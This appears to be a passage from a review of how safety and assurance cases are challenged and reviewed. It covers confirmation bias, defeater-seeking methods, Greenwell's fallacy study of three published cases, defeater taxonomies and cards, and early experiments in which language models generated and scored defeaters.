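Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT and a prominent critic of safety cases, argues that *confirmation bias* leads authors to leave out unfavourable facts. People whose goal is to show that a system is safe will concentrate on evidence that it is, and will interpret what they find to fit. In a 2020 talk, reported in Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020), she told engineers who use hazard analysis to prove safety that "you are using it wrong and your goal is futile". She wants them to produce safety requirements while designing the system, so that they build safety in rather than evaluate it afterwards.

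The criticism also applies to reviewers. In a 2014 discussion on an engineering mailing list, Andrew Rae paraphrased Leveson as saying that a safety case puts the regulator in the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator should be their adversary. This could happen to Ruth. Every box in the diagram gives her a reason to think the pump is safe, and she may spend three days carefully checking those reasons, all of which the developer chose.

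Leveson would instead have the regulator prescribe what developers must do. In the same thread, headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) wrote that following a required process isn't subject to confirmation bias, because nobody has to select what to tell the regulator. This deals with the selection of evidence for the file, but not with the judgements engineers make while following the process, such as whether a skin reaction counts as a hazard. Yuan and Kelly also observe that developers could follow the prescribed processes and still leave hazards insufficiently controlled.

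Some people objected to the claim about reviewers. Peter Ladkin (2014), of the University of Bielefeld, asked why civil aviation's designated engineering representatives (DERs) don't suffer from the bias "in spades" if it is such a big problem. DERs are engineers whom the US aviation regulator authorises to approve technical data on its behalf. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), another thread on the list, objected to the term itself. The contributor read Leveson as saying that people are more likely to conclude wrongly that a system is safe under a safety-case regime than where developers must apply specific measures and tick them off. This might be true, they wrote, but "confirmation bias" in its original sense doesn't explain it.

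Another message in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* came from someone who knew companies that presented the same cases for the same equipment under both regimes, and who saw no systematic bias in how assessors approached the work. This is one person's impression of colleagues he or she respects, so it can't settle much. It would help to know how often assessors in each regime approve something they shouldn't.

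There is much less dispute that people who write safety cases are at risk of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some criticisms for resting on false premises, such as that developers only produce a case at the end of development, but they accept the risk of confirmation bias as a credible objection. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further, writing that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of the bias.

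### Looking for defeaters on purpose

Rushby accepts that authors are prone to confirmation bias. To counter it, he wants people to look for defeaters as systematically as they look for hazards, and to record each one with the analysis that answered it. He later developed this idea with Robin Bloomfield of Adelard, a British safety consultancy, in an approach they call Assurance 2.0. The British military standard already included something similar in 2004. Yuan and Kelly quote its statement that people should challenge the evidence and arguments throughout the system's life "in an attempt to refute them". They add that too often nobody takes on this role.

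Rushby tests a reasoning step by imagining a situation in which the higher claim is false and checking whether at least one of the lower claims rules it out. Suppose a patient has a severe allergic reaction to the pump. The pump is then not adequately safe, yet the claims about blood sugar and infection could all be true, so the step fails.

When a step rests on evidence, the reviewer imagines a faulty product that would still pass the checks. Yuan and Kelly give the example of 400 tests in which the pump never exceeds its maximum dose. These tests would miss a fault that appears only after the pump has run for longer than it did in any of them. The developer might respond with a mathematical proof that covers runs of every length, or show that the software carries nothing over from one cycle to the next, so longer tests would reveal nothing new.

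Rushby assumes from the start that management is disciplined enough to ensure that known hazards are disclosed, and he regards failure to disclose them as malpractice. This is a reasonable way to limit a discussion of method, but it excludes the worst form of the knowledge gap. A systematic search can make an author take a known complaint seriously, though it can't do much for the reviewer if the author has decided to withhold the complaint.

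Three methods turn the general advice into a procedure. They are easiest to compare on a single claim, which here is that the pump's hazard log is complete.

#### Eliminative argumentation

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, developed *eliminative argumentation* from an idea of Francis Bacon's, that a theory becomes more tenable as people eliminate the reasons for doubting it. Rushby's account of the method implies roughly these steps for the hazard log:

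1. State the claim: the log lists every hazard of the pump.
2. Look for reasons why the claim could be false. Perhaps patients react to the pump's materials, and the log doesn't mention it.
3. Look for reasons why the support might not be enough. The team may have followed a rigorous process that considers only faults in the machine, and a reaction to a pump in perfect order isn't a fault.
4. Look for reasons to doubt the support itself. The minutes may list a diabetes specialist who left before the session began.
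5. Try to eliminate each doubt with evidence or further argument, and leave the others visible.

The doubts in step 4 are *undermining* defeaters, a category that other writers added to rebutting and undercutting defeaters. Goodenough and his colleagues draw the result as a "confidence map", which shows the ways a claim could fail and how the developer has countered them.

One rough measure of confidence in an argument is the share of defeaters, or doubts, that it has withstood. Rushby objects that anyone can inflate this number. If the developer has answered three doubts out of five, the score is 60 per cent. If the developer then adds ten weak doubts and answers them all, the score rises to 13 out of 15, or about 87 per cent, although the system is no safer and the two awkward doubts are still unanswered.

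He also thinks defeaters should test a case and not become its main subject. There is no criterion for deciding that a list of doubts is complete. The most telling doubts are about how the system is meant to achieve safety, so somebody has to explain that first. Ruth can't ask a sharp question about the blockage alarm until she knows what the alarm is supposed to do. Catalogues of common defeaters can give reviewers a starting point, but they won't contain this manufacturer's complaints.

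#### Challenging the case while building it

Hawkins gives the job to the developers, and has them do it throughout. They build one level of the argument, stop, and look for significant challenges to every part of it. They then choose a response to each, carry it out, and only after that build the next level. The possible responses are to:

- rebut the challenge;
- change the system or the argument;
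- add an argument for having confidence in the doubtful part;
- add an argument about how people will operate the system;
- monitor the system in use for signs that the challenge is correct.

Hawkins's developers raise two challenges to the hazard log. The first is a general concern that the process for identifying hazards may have missed some. The second is a report from earlier use of infusion pumps, which shows that patients can have allergic reactions to the materials. The developers add this hazard to the log and a new claim about it to the diagram. They answer the general challenge by arguing that experienced people followed a clear and rigorous process and reviewed the result thoroughly. They also set up a way for users to report new hazards.

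Adding allergic reactions to the hazard log corrects the log, but a reviewer should not be satisfied with that. The omission is also evidence about the process, which missed a hazard that somebody already knew about. If the developers argue that the process was rigorous, they need to explain how that happened. Otherwise they have only added the missing entry, and are still citing the process that missed it as a reason for confidence.

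Hawkins recommends keeping a record of the challenges, hidden behind the main diagram if necessary to keep the core argument clear. This could help someone in Ruth's position a lot, because it would give them some of the developers' knowledge of how their pump might fail. But the developers also decide which challenges to write down. Hawkins demonstrates the method only on this small example, and leaves trials on more complex cases, and by independent safety case developers, to future work.

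#### A structured argument between two people

Yuan and Kelly wanted rules for the exchange between the person who defends a safety argument and the person who attacks it. *Computer-assisted safety argument review* sets out such rules and describes DiaSAR, software built at the University of York to enforce them. The *proposer* enters the argument in GSN. The *reviewer* can then attach six kinds of comment to its parts. On the claim that the hazard log is complete, she could use them like this:

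- A *query* asks for information, such as what counts as a hazard.
- A *question* has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a doctor took part.
- A *challenge* asks why anyone should believe that the log is complete.
- A *counter-argument* supports the opposite conclusion, for example by citing allergic reactions that the log omits.
- A *resolution demand* points to two statements that seem to conflict, such as this claim and a later mention of an unlisted hazard.
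- A *comment* is for anything else.

The rules require the proposer to answer a counter-argument by either defending the claim or withdrawing it. After a challenge, he must give a justification, make a supporting claim or withdraw. One way to withdraw is to say that he doesn't know. He must respond to every open point before handing the argument back, and the software keeps a record of the whole exchange.

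The software makes it easy for a reviewer to ask for an explanation and hard for a proposer to avoid giving one. It helps less when the reviewer lacks relevant knowledge. Ruth can choose "counter-argument" from a menu, but she can't write one about the allergic reactions unless she has heard of them.

York's team evaluated the current version of the software with two safety engineers and two experts in human–computer interaction. Each engineer spent about an hour creating a safety case and reviewing it, while an experimenter watched and answered questions. Both finished without difficulty and liked the software. The two interaction experts completed five small tasks without help and then filled in a usability questionnaire. Their scores averaged 4.3 on a scale from 0 (very poor design) to 5 (perfect). Four safety engineers and two interaction experts had tried an earlier prototype.

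These results suggest that people can learn to use DiaSAR. They don't show whether it helps reviewers find more faults, because nobody planted faults in an argument or compared DiaSAR with an ordinary review. The same engineer also proposed and reviewed, which removed the knowledge gap between developer and reviewer. According to the paper, the quality of the review will depend largely on the participants' "strategic wisdom".

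### Whether to ask an insider or an outsider

If reviewers miss things because they know too little, one answer is to use reviewers who know more. The people who know most about the pump are those who built it. SCSC remarks that they are often the hardest to convince, which is plausible but not a research finding. A test engineer who has watched the alarm fail on a cold morning has a reason for doubt that Ruth could never find in the documents.

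The same engineer may have spent four years on the pump, have a manager who wants it on sale by spring, and have already decided that the cold morning was a fluke. Detailed knowledge of a system gives people more reasons to doubt it, but commitment to the design gives them reasons to explain those doubts away. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the person and the company. Hawkins thinks that leaving challenges to reviewers encourages developers to look only at the positive side, so he makes developers challenge themselves. He also adds independent review to find unstated assumptions and bring in counter-evidence from elsewhere.

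Rushby notes that motivated outsiders are effective critics of other people's arguments. Not knowing the system can even help. An engineer who has spent five years on a braking system may assume that "when both wheels are down" means the same as "after landing", and a newcomer is more likely to ask whether it always does. But being new to the system doesn't help an outsider find facts that insiders haven't disclosed, such as a complaint in the developer's files. The outsider's motivation also matters, since one who hopes for more work from the developer may prefer not to find too much.

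Some people know a great deal about a system without having designed it or written its safety case, which makes the choice less stark. The Nimrod maintenance staff were such people, and for the pump it might be a diabetes nurse. In SCSC's own insulin pump example, the author considers whether patients might alter the device, and answers partly that patients are generally considered responsible and that nobody has reported any tampering. Ruth would probably accept this, but a nurse might know of patients who had connected older pumps to homemade dosing software and had seen no reason to tell the manufacturer.

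## Published assurance cases examined again by independent readers

Few developers publish their safety cases, but outsiders can review the published ones for themselves. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), did this because they had noticed faulty reasoning in safety arguments while analysing accidents, and suspected that it was common. They searched for public safety arguments and found eight, in fields that included commuter rail, car engineering and nuclear engineering. They then chose three that people without expert knowledge of the field could follow:

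- a plan by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, to reduce the vertical distance that aircraft must keep from each other;
- a Swiss proposal to store radioactive waste in a formation called the Opalinus Clay, supposedly stable enough to keep the store safe for at least ten million years;
- a preliminary study for a safety case that would cover the whole of European airspace under a single air traffic organisation.

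Two of the four authors, reviewers A and B, read all three cases separately. Both knew the basics of fallacies from philosophy, and A had more experience with logic. Each highlighted any reasoning he thought was faulty and wrote a short note saying why. They then combined their notes and agreed on which comments described real faults. They counted irrelevant support and missing evidence as faults, as well as textbook errors such as generalising from too few examples.

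### What the two readers found

| Case | What they read | Reader A | Reader B | Found by both | Distinct faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 9 pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Opalinus Clay | 22 pages of prose | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Greenwell and colleagues give every figure here except the number of faults found by both readers, which comes from subtraction. In the first case, the readers found 15 and 18 faults, a total of 33, but only 29 were distinct, so both readers must have found four of them. In the Opalinus Clay case, the readers later agreed that one of A's three faults was valid reasoning, which left two.

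The most common fault in the vertical separation case was support that was irrelevant to the claim above it. For example, one claim was that "there is sufficient direct evidence" that the design of the flight crew training was valid. Only one of its four premises was about validity. The other three were that the developers had specified various aspects of the training, but training can be specified in detail and still teach the wrong manoeuvre. To show that the design was valid, the authors needed something like evidence that trained crews respond correctly.

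In the whole airspace case, one argument addressed each geographic area separately, and the other addressed the rules for the airspace as a whole. Neither covered what happens between areas, such as when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next area. The combination could be unsafe even if each area followed its own rules perfectly. Both readers found this omission in both arguments.

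The criticisms of the Opalinus Clay case were milder. A panel of experts had decided which uncertain scenarios to analyse, and Greenwell and colleagues thought the case should mention some of the scenarios it rejected and the panel's reasons. The case described its treatment of uncertainty as pessimistic or conservative without giving evidence. It also assumed that anyone who disturbed the store in future would use roughly present-day technology, although Greenwell and colleagues admit that it is hard to see how to avoid this assumption over ten million years.

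That makes about three faults a page in the first case, seven a page in the third, and two in 22 pages for the Swiss Opalinus Clay case. The Swiss case may have been much better, and both readers found it the most convincing of the three. But it was also the only one they read as prose. A diagram puts each claim in its own box with its support directly beneath, so a mismatch is easy to see, while a reader can miss the same mismatch in a well-written paragraph. The vertical separation case also had a prose version, which might have supplied some of the missing reasons, but the readers used only the diagrams to keep the job manageable. Three cases aren't enough to separate these explanations.

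### How little the two lists had in common

The two readers' totals, 15 and 18, were similar, but their findings did not agree at all once the faults were sorted by type. The four shared faults in the vertical separation case were all instances of one bad inference, which the argument used fifteen times. B flagged every instance, while A flagged the first few and then decided to ignore the rest.

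Of the 13 faults of other types in the case, A found ten and B found the other three. Each reader also marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, but not the same two. B's total was higher only because B was more patient in marking the repeated inference. Excluding that inference, A found eleven faults and B found three.

The readers' findings overlapped more on the whole airspace case, where both found four of the 14 faults. Two of these were the missing interactions between areas, and the other two concerned language. Across all three cases, the readers agreed on 45 distinct faults. Both had found eight of them, and only one reader had found each of the other 37.

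After discussion, though, the two readers accepted nearly everything on each other's lists. The withdrawn fault in the Opalinus Clay case is the only one they dropped, according to the published tallies. So they differed mostly in what they noticed, and much less in what they considered wrong once it was pointed out. A project that relies on a single reviewer could therefore miss many faults that a second would catch. On the first case, A alone would have reported about half of the faults that the pair eventually agreed on.

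The agreement between A and B deserves some caution, since they were colleagues who expected to find many fallacies, and nobody who had worked on the three cases was there to respond. Greenwell and colleagues also say they used two readers to collect a fuller set of faults, not to measure consistency. Still, they call the disparity significant, and it is hard to see how the readers' expectations could have made the two lists so different.

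### Estimating what both of them missed

If two readers find mostly different faults, there are probably more that neither has found. Biologists have a method for this kind of problem, called *capture-recapture*. They catch some animals, mark them, let them go and catch a second batch. If few animals in the second batch carry a mark, the population is probably large. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, studied its use in software inspections, where each inspector's list of defects is one batch. The simplest formula is:

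estimated total = (number A found × number B found) ÷ number both found

The estimate comes from the overlap between the two readers' lists. B found 4 of A's 15 faults in the vertical separation case, or about 27 per cent. If B's 18 faults were also 27 per cent of the total, there were about 68 faults. The two readers found 29 between them, so about 39 would still be in the diagrams. The same formula gives 20 faults for the whole airspace case, six of them undiscovered. It gives no estimate for the Opalinus Clay, because no fault was on both lists and the calculation would require dividing by zero.

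Greenwell and colleagues did not make this calculation. It is only an illustration, and the figure of 68 in particular is unreliable. One reason is that A stopped flagging the repeated inference. A had presumably seen the later instances and just didn't bother to mark them, but the formula treats them as faults that A missed. The estimate changes a lot with the way the repeats are handled:

- With the counts as recorded, it is 15 × 18 ÷ 4, or about 68.
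- If A had marked all fifteen repeats, it would be 26 × 18 ÷ 15, or about 31.
- If the repeated inference counts as a single fault, it is 12 × 4 ÷ 1, or 48.
- If the repeated inference is left out, the readers have 11 faults and 3 faults with none in common, and there is no estimate.

Chapman's correction for small samples adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result. El-Emam and Laitenberger found it the best of six methods for two inspectors. It always gives an estimate. Here it gives 60 for the counts as recorded and 47 with the repeated inference left out, but neither is very reliable.

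The other reason is that the formula is valid only if every fault is equally easy to see. If some faults are obvious and others are subtle, both readers find the obvious ones, their lists overlap a good deal, and the formula gives a low estimate of how many faults remain. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections of a document with 30 defects to measure this error. When ten defects were easy to find, twenty were very hard and both inspectors had average ability, the simple formula typically gave an answer 60 per cent too low, or 12 defects instead of 30. In the vertical separation case, this error would make the estimate of 68 too small, while A's habit of skipping repeats makes it too large, and nobody knows which effect is bigger.

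*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) found that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. El-Emam and Laitenberger reply that an inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. A project manager usually wants to know only whether to inspect the document again, and might do so if the first inspection seems to have found less than, for example, 57 per cent of the defects, which a literature review gives as the average for code inspections. That is a fair point, but the vertical separation estimate isn't accurate enough even for this decision. It is either 68 faults or 31, depending on whether A kept using the highlighter. If there are 68, the readers have found 43 per cent and the manager should order another review, but if there are 31, they have found 93 per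 cent and the manager can stop.

Even without the formula, a manager can conclude that if two careful people have read the same nine pages and share only one repeated complaint, a third reader is likely to find something new.

### What a reader with domain knowledge added

Greenwell and colleagues examined the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems, and a system can be safe even if the argument for it is bad. The flight crew training, for example, may have been excellent even though three of the four premises were irrelevant. Their tally of 29 faults also counts a misleading word the same way as a missing hazard, so not every fault is necessarily a danger.

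The two air traffic cases were preliminary, so later versions might have corrected some of the faults. An outsider could follow all three cases, so the study left out the kind in which reviewers have the most trouble finding the argument. This probably made faults in reasoning easier to find. It also meant that the study did little to test whether a reader knew enough about the engineering.

Ladkin, the computer scientist who defended assessors against Leveson's charge of confirmation bias, specialises in dependable systems and has more of that knowledge. He had already criticised one of the same cases. The RVSM plan reduced the minimum vertical separation between aircraft from 2,000 feet to 1,000, and AVweb's *RVSM May Not Be Safe* reports his concern that this leaves pilots little room to follow a collision-avoidance instruction to climb or descend. An aircraft that climbs to avoid a second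 one may come too close to a third, whose pilot then has to take evasive action as well.

In *The RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case*, Ladkin describes raising this with Eurocontrol. He had cited three incidents: an airliner that climbed unexpectedly over the North Atlantic, a chain reaction between aircraft over Switzerland, and the mid-air collision over Lake Constance. Eurocontrol's managers met him for about three hours and told him he had misunderstood the argument. They said an earlier project had calculated the risk across the different kinds of encounter and shown that it was lower with collision-avoidance systems than without them.

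Ladkin read the documents they gave him. The hazard assessment divided encounters into types, but covered only pairs of aircraft. The earlier project had run simulations based on a couple of days of radar data and seen nothing alarming, but he found no sign of the calculation the managers had described. He also argued that so little data could never support the case statistically. Eurocontrol wanted no more than one collision in every 200 to 400 million flight hours, and he estimated that European traffic would take 10 to 20 years to build up that many hours.

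This is Ladkin's account of the meeting, and AVweb reports that Eurocontrol's officials denied his claim that they had ignored such incidents. But anyone can check his point about pairs of aircraft by looking for a third aircraft in the hazard assessment. He needed knowledge of how collision-avoidance systems behave and a collection of incident reports to make that point, and the diagrams supplied neither. Greenwell's readers recorded only one omission of key evidence in this case, and their paper doesn't describe it. They could see most of what they found from the diagrams alone.

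An international team of specialists also reviewed the safety assessment for the Opalinus Clay project at the request of the Swiss energy office. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Radioactive Waste Management* presents the team's consensus view. A consensus is convenient for a government that has to make a decision, but separate lists of the problems each specialist found would be more informative for judging how reliable reviewers are, because they would show how many specialists had noticed each problem independently.

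### Lists of what can go wrong

Greenwell and colleagues also wanted to help future reviewers, including those with no training in logic, so they drew up a checklist. They started from five existing lists of fallacies, the longest of which had 107 entries, removed the ones they thought unlikely in a safety argument, and merged near-duplicates. This left 33 fallacies in eight categories:

- *Circular reasoning* uses the claim to support itself.
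- *Diversionary arguments* bury a weak claim in irrelevant material.
- *Fallacious appeals* rely on irrelevant authorities or comparisons.
- *Mathematical fallacies* are mistakes with probability and statistics, such as drawing conclusions from too small a sample.
- *Unsupported assertions* have no evidence.
- *Anecdotal arguments* show that something holds in some circumstances and assume that it holds in all of them.
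- *Omission of key evidence* leaves out something that an otherwise complete argument needs, such as how the parts of a system interact.
- *Linguistic fallacies* depend on vague or ambiguous words.

They had first tried grouping the fallacies by the way each one damages an argument, for example by making it irrelevant or insufficient. They gave this up partly because a reviewer would have to know what was wrong with an argument before looking it up. Their final categories mostly follow the kind of argument being made, so a reviewer who sees a failure rate can turn to the mathematical fallacies without already suspecting a problem.

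Each entry has a definition and examples. One example of *arguing from ignorance* is the claim that all credible hazards have been identified because there is no evidence of any others. The claim is fallacious unless the author can point to a thorough search that found no others. A reviewer could apply that entry to almost any hazard log, including the insulin pump's.

Some of the exclusions are debatable. Greenwell and colleagues assumed that safety arguments contain no deliberate deception, so their list does not help reviewers detect it. They also dropped *hasty inductive generalisation* (drawing a conclusion from too little evidence), because it was so broad that it covered most of the other entries, and they dropped *drawing the wrong conclusion*. Those two labels accounted for 7 of the 29 faults in the vertical separation case, so a reviewer who found the same seven faults today would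 have to classify them under other labels.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, cast the net wider. They wanted a list of defeaters, or reasons for doubt, of every kind. They searched twenty years of research papers, and often found partial assurance cases with no mention of defeaters, which they set aside. Including arguments about small drones that their own team had written, they ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of the authors independently gave each defeater a label, then compared and merged the labels until they agreed on seven categories. Their examples are about drones:

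- *Logical fallacies:* the battery won't fail if the battery works correctly.
- *Contextual defeaters:* the wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery.
- *Evidence validity defeaters:* the tests that set the maximum wind speed didn't include turbulence.
- *Requirements defeaters:* nobody designed the diagnostics to check the communications system.
- *Structural defeaters:* a short circuit damages the transmitter, and there is no backup.
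- *Adversarial defeaters:* someone jams the signal on purpose.
- *Uncertainty defeaters:* random turbulence stops the drone from avoiding an obstacle.

Only the first category deals with the same subject as the 2006 list. The other six are mostly about the world outside the argument, which is where Ladkin found his objection. For the logical fallacies, Gohar and colleagues returned to the grouping by relevance, acceptability and sufficiency that Greenwell's team had tried and abandoned, and they credit it to Greenwell's paper. They also brought back hasty generalisation. There is no settled way to divide up bad arguments, although this may not matter much as long as a reviewer can find what she needs.

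Six arguments is a small base for a general taxonomy, and Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of public safety cases limited them. They also note that the categories overlap. A more basic limitation is that they collected defeaters that somebody had already published. If reviewers tend to overlook some kind of problem, it will be missing from the papers and therefore from the taxonomy.

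### A card for each doubt

After studying the kinds of defeater, the same group looked at how people record them. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, surveyed 46 papers and identified 16 things that a good record of a defeater should contain, such as where it came from, what assumptions it rests on and what risk remains after the developers have dealt with it. They arranged these on a standard card under six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. They filled in two cards as case studies, one for a drone and one for a circuit made of DNA, and published twelve more from seven systems.

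The drone card challenges a claim that the aircraft reliably detects everything flying near it. The safety argument relied on combining several sensors, assuming that one would make up for another's errors. According to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can make shared errors worse, and the problem appears in glare near the horizon or under partial cloud. To fix this, the developers would stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun.

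A reviewer can compare the cause and the remedy when they are on the same card. Keeping the camera away from the sun should help with glare, but it is hard to see how it would help with cloud, and she doesn't need to know much about drones to ask about that. In an ordinary assurance case, the cause and the remedy might be in different documents, and the diagram might show only that the developers had answered the defeater.

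Knowing who raised the defeater could be just as useful. Gohar and colleagues ask for the professional background of the people involved, though not their names. If all the cards for an insulin pump came from software engineers, a reviewer would know to consult a nurse. Gohar and colleagues also want developers to keep the defeaters they rejected, along with their reasons, which is close to what Greenwell's readers wanted from the Opalinus Clay panel.

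Cards take time to fill in, and a developer can produce a large stack of them about trivial problems. Gohar and colleagues call this *defeater hacking* and say that their format doesn't prevent it. Rushby warned about the same trick when he objected to measuring confidence by the share of doubts answered. A stack of cards may be even more persuasive than a percentage, because it looks like a lot of work.

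### Whether a list helps reviewers find omissions

None of these papers tests whether reviewers with a list find more faults than reviewers without one. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials of their list, and Gohar and colleagues left user studies of both the taxonomy and the cards to future work. In an earlier technical report with the same title as the 2006 paper, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight (2005) demonstrated the fallacy list on real cases. They used the three cases that had helped them write it, so they showed only that the list can sort faults they had already found.

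The cards give a similar impression. Simulated trials revealed the drone's sensor problem, which flight data then confirmed, and laboratory work revealed the problem with the DNA circuit. Both defeaters were discovered by running the system, before anyone filled in a card. Gohar and colleagues do report that filling in the cards revealed unstated assumptions in the original arguments, so writing down a known problem may help people notice what else it depends on. But they designed the cards, and other people may fill them in with less care.

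Gohar and colleagues warn that sticking to fixed categories could also make reviewers less creative, especially at finding novel defeaters. A reviewer who has worked through all seven categories is likely to feel finished even if she has missed some defeaters.

Some entries should be more helpful than others. A reviewer who reads "Omission of key evidence" learns that something may be missing, but not what. The uncertainty category includes "unknown unknowns", such as an unforeseen phenomenon that confuses the drone's obstacle detection, and it isn't clear how anyone could act on that. Gohar and colleagues themselves complain in the cards paper that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work."

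The entry on how parts interact is more promising because it gives the reviewer a question to ask. Asking it about the vertical separation case might lead even a reviewer who knew nothing about aviation to wonder what happens when three aircraft are close together. She would still need someone like Ladkin to tell her that a chain reaction had already happened over Switzerland.

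## Experiments with human and machine reviewers

Researchers have done little more to test safety cases as a whole than to test lists of defeaters. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". The main evaluation they found relied on published papers and interviews with practitioners, and they describe reports from big projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. All three work on safety cases at the University of York, so they had no obvious reason to disparage the method.

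They don't conclude that safety cases fail. Researchers have not shown that most other safety activities work either, because the effect on safety is very hard to measure. Those who study safety cases also have few public examples, companies can't share their data, and there is little money for experiments. Habli and colleagues see no point in testing whether a safety case has any effect, because it costs money that could have paid for other safety work and so must have some effect, even if only a bad one. They want researchers to write down rival accounts of how a safety case changes what people do, including unflattering ones, and look for observations that fit one account better than another.

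This approach would be a good way to test whether reviewers comment on presentation because they can't find the argument or because those comments are easier to make. If the second explanation is right, giving reviewers more time might help.

### Formal arguments, and five proposed measurements

Some computer scientists want to write assurance arguments partly or wholly in formal logic, so that software can check them. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon surveyed twenty papers that propose this. Six claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion, but none offered substantial evidence.

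Graydon also explains why the checks might achieve less than people expect. A *formal fallacy* is a flaw that is still visible after you replace every term with a meaningless symbol, such as a conclusion that appears among its own premises. Software can find these. An *informal fallacy* depends on what the words mean. If someone tells a logic program that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, it will prove that the Desert Bank is next to a river. Greenwell's two readers found seven kinds of fallacy in the published cases they read, and Graydon judged none of them strictly formal. Human reviewers might miss formal fallacies too, but nobody knows how often.

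Graydon proposes measuring five things, and three of them concern reviewers directly:

- *Fault-finding.* One group of volunteers checks an argument for informal fallacies only, and another checks it for both kinds. The experimenters compare the time taken and count the formal fallacies that people miss.
- *Comprehension.* Readers with different jobs and training read the same argument in ordinary language or in logic, and the experimenters test their speed and understanding.
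- *Judging evidence.* Several assessors decide whether the same evidence is sufficient. The right answer is probably unknown, but if their answers are far apart, at least some of them must be wrong.

The remaining two are about how long authors take to turn an argument into logic and how many mistakes they make when filling in a standard argument template.

### Diagrams, tables and prose

There are very few controlled experiments on people reviewing assurance cases. Hobbs ran an experiment on notation, but it tested whether notation influences the structure of the argument, which is a question about writing cases. The nearest evidence about readers is indirect because it comes from experiments on other engineering documents.

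Experiments on whether diagrams help readers have had mixed results. *Model comprehension for security risk assessment* reports two studies, with 69 and 83 participants, that compared tables with diagrams of the security risks to a system. People with tables gave more precise and complete answers to questions about threats and weaknesses. In *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019) compared graphical and written notes about risk on the same type of diagram. People understood both equally well, but those with the graphical notes spent 23 per cent less time on each task. Staron, Burden and Heldal found, in a study of 87 students in Italy and Sweden, that adding diagrams to a requirements document improved comprehension without changing the time people took.

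These results may not conflict. A table suits a reader who wants to look something up, such as which hazard an inspection report concerns. A diagram might be better for seeing that the argument about the press has no branch for the plunger. The Italian and Swedish students also had both the diagrams and the text, whereas the risk experiment made people use one or the other.

All three experiments tested whether people understood a document, which is only the start of a review. Ruth, for example, understood both boxes of the press argument. None of the experiments measured how many readers noticed a planted fault, so the results can't explain why Greenwell's readers found so many faults in diagrams and so few in prose.

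### How far two experts agree about a doubt

There is a little more evidence on how people judge doubts that have already been written down. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reanalysed about 170 such doubts, called defeaters, that a large language model (a text-generating program like those behind ChatGPT) had produced in an earlier study. They concerned two assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from its own particle beams.

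Two safety experts had scored each defeater's account of what was wrong, where in the argument the problem lay, and why it mattered. Each part scored 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One defeater was the objection that the collider relied entirely on a single system to detect escaping particles. It scored 2 for what was wrong and 2 for where, but 1 for why it mattered, because it assumed a fault without describing one.

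Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When the two experts scored the 75 cruise control defeaters on why they mattered, they gave the same score to 42, or 56 per cent. One expert gave a 2 to 55 of the defeaters and the other gave a 2 to 50, so two people scoring at random in the same proportions as the experts would agree about 57 per cent of the time. Kappa was therefore −0.02. The highest of the six kappas was 0.44, for scores on where the cruise control problems lay.

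Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, if nearly everything gets the same score, and most of the disagreements were between "generic" and "specific". Even so, these experts disagreed about the quality of the same doubts, whereas Greenwell's readers differed mainly in what they noticed. The experts might have converged if they had talked.

Rohlinger and colleagues then built a program to do the scoring. It averaged 0.84 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of items a program finds with the share of its answers that are right. They trained it on the defeaters that the experts had agreed about, so it learned to imitate two people on the easier examples. A program like this is useful because it applies the same standard every time, but that standard could still be wrong.

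### Early machine searches for defeaters

The search for defeaters was one of the first parts of review that researchers tried to automate. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, one claim at a time and asked it for every defeater it could find. They used 61 claims from the collider's assurance case and six about a small drone's battery. Human analysts had already recorded 123 defeaters for these claims.

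Given no description of either system, GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the known defeaters, partly matched over a third, and missed 17. The two people who judged the matches agreed far more (kappa of 0.81) than the experts who scored defeaters for quality, since it is much easier to agree that two sentences raise the same doubt than that the doubt is a good one.

One claim concerned what the collider's protection system does when it loses a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether 10 MHz was the right signal to watch, but GPT-3.5 didn't. Gohar and Lutz found that GPT-3.5 generally struggled with defeaters that challenged an unstated assumption, which are also the ones human reviewers most need help with.

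When Gohar and Lutz pressed the model for more doubts about the drone's battery, it suggested five plausible ones that their team had not recorded. One was that something might interfere with the drone in flight and force it to keep dodging, such as an attack by birds, which does happen. The model also suggested defeaters about budget constraints. Gohar and Lutz counted how many known defeaters it found, but not how many useless ones an analyst would have to read to find the useful ones.

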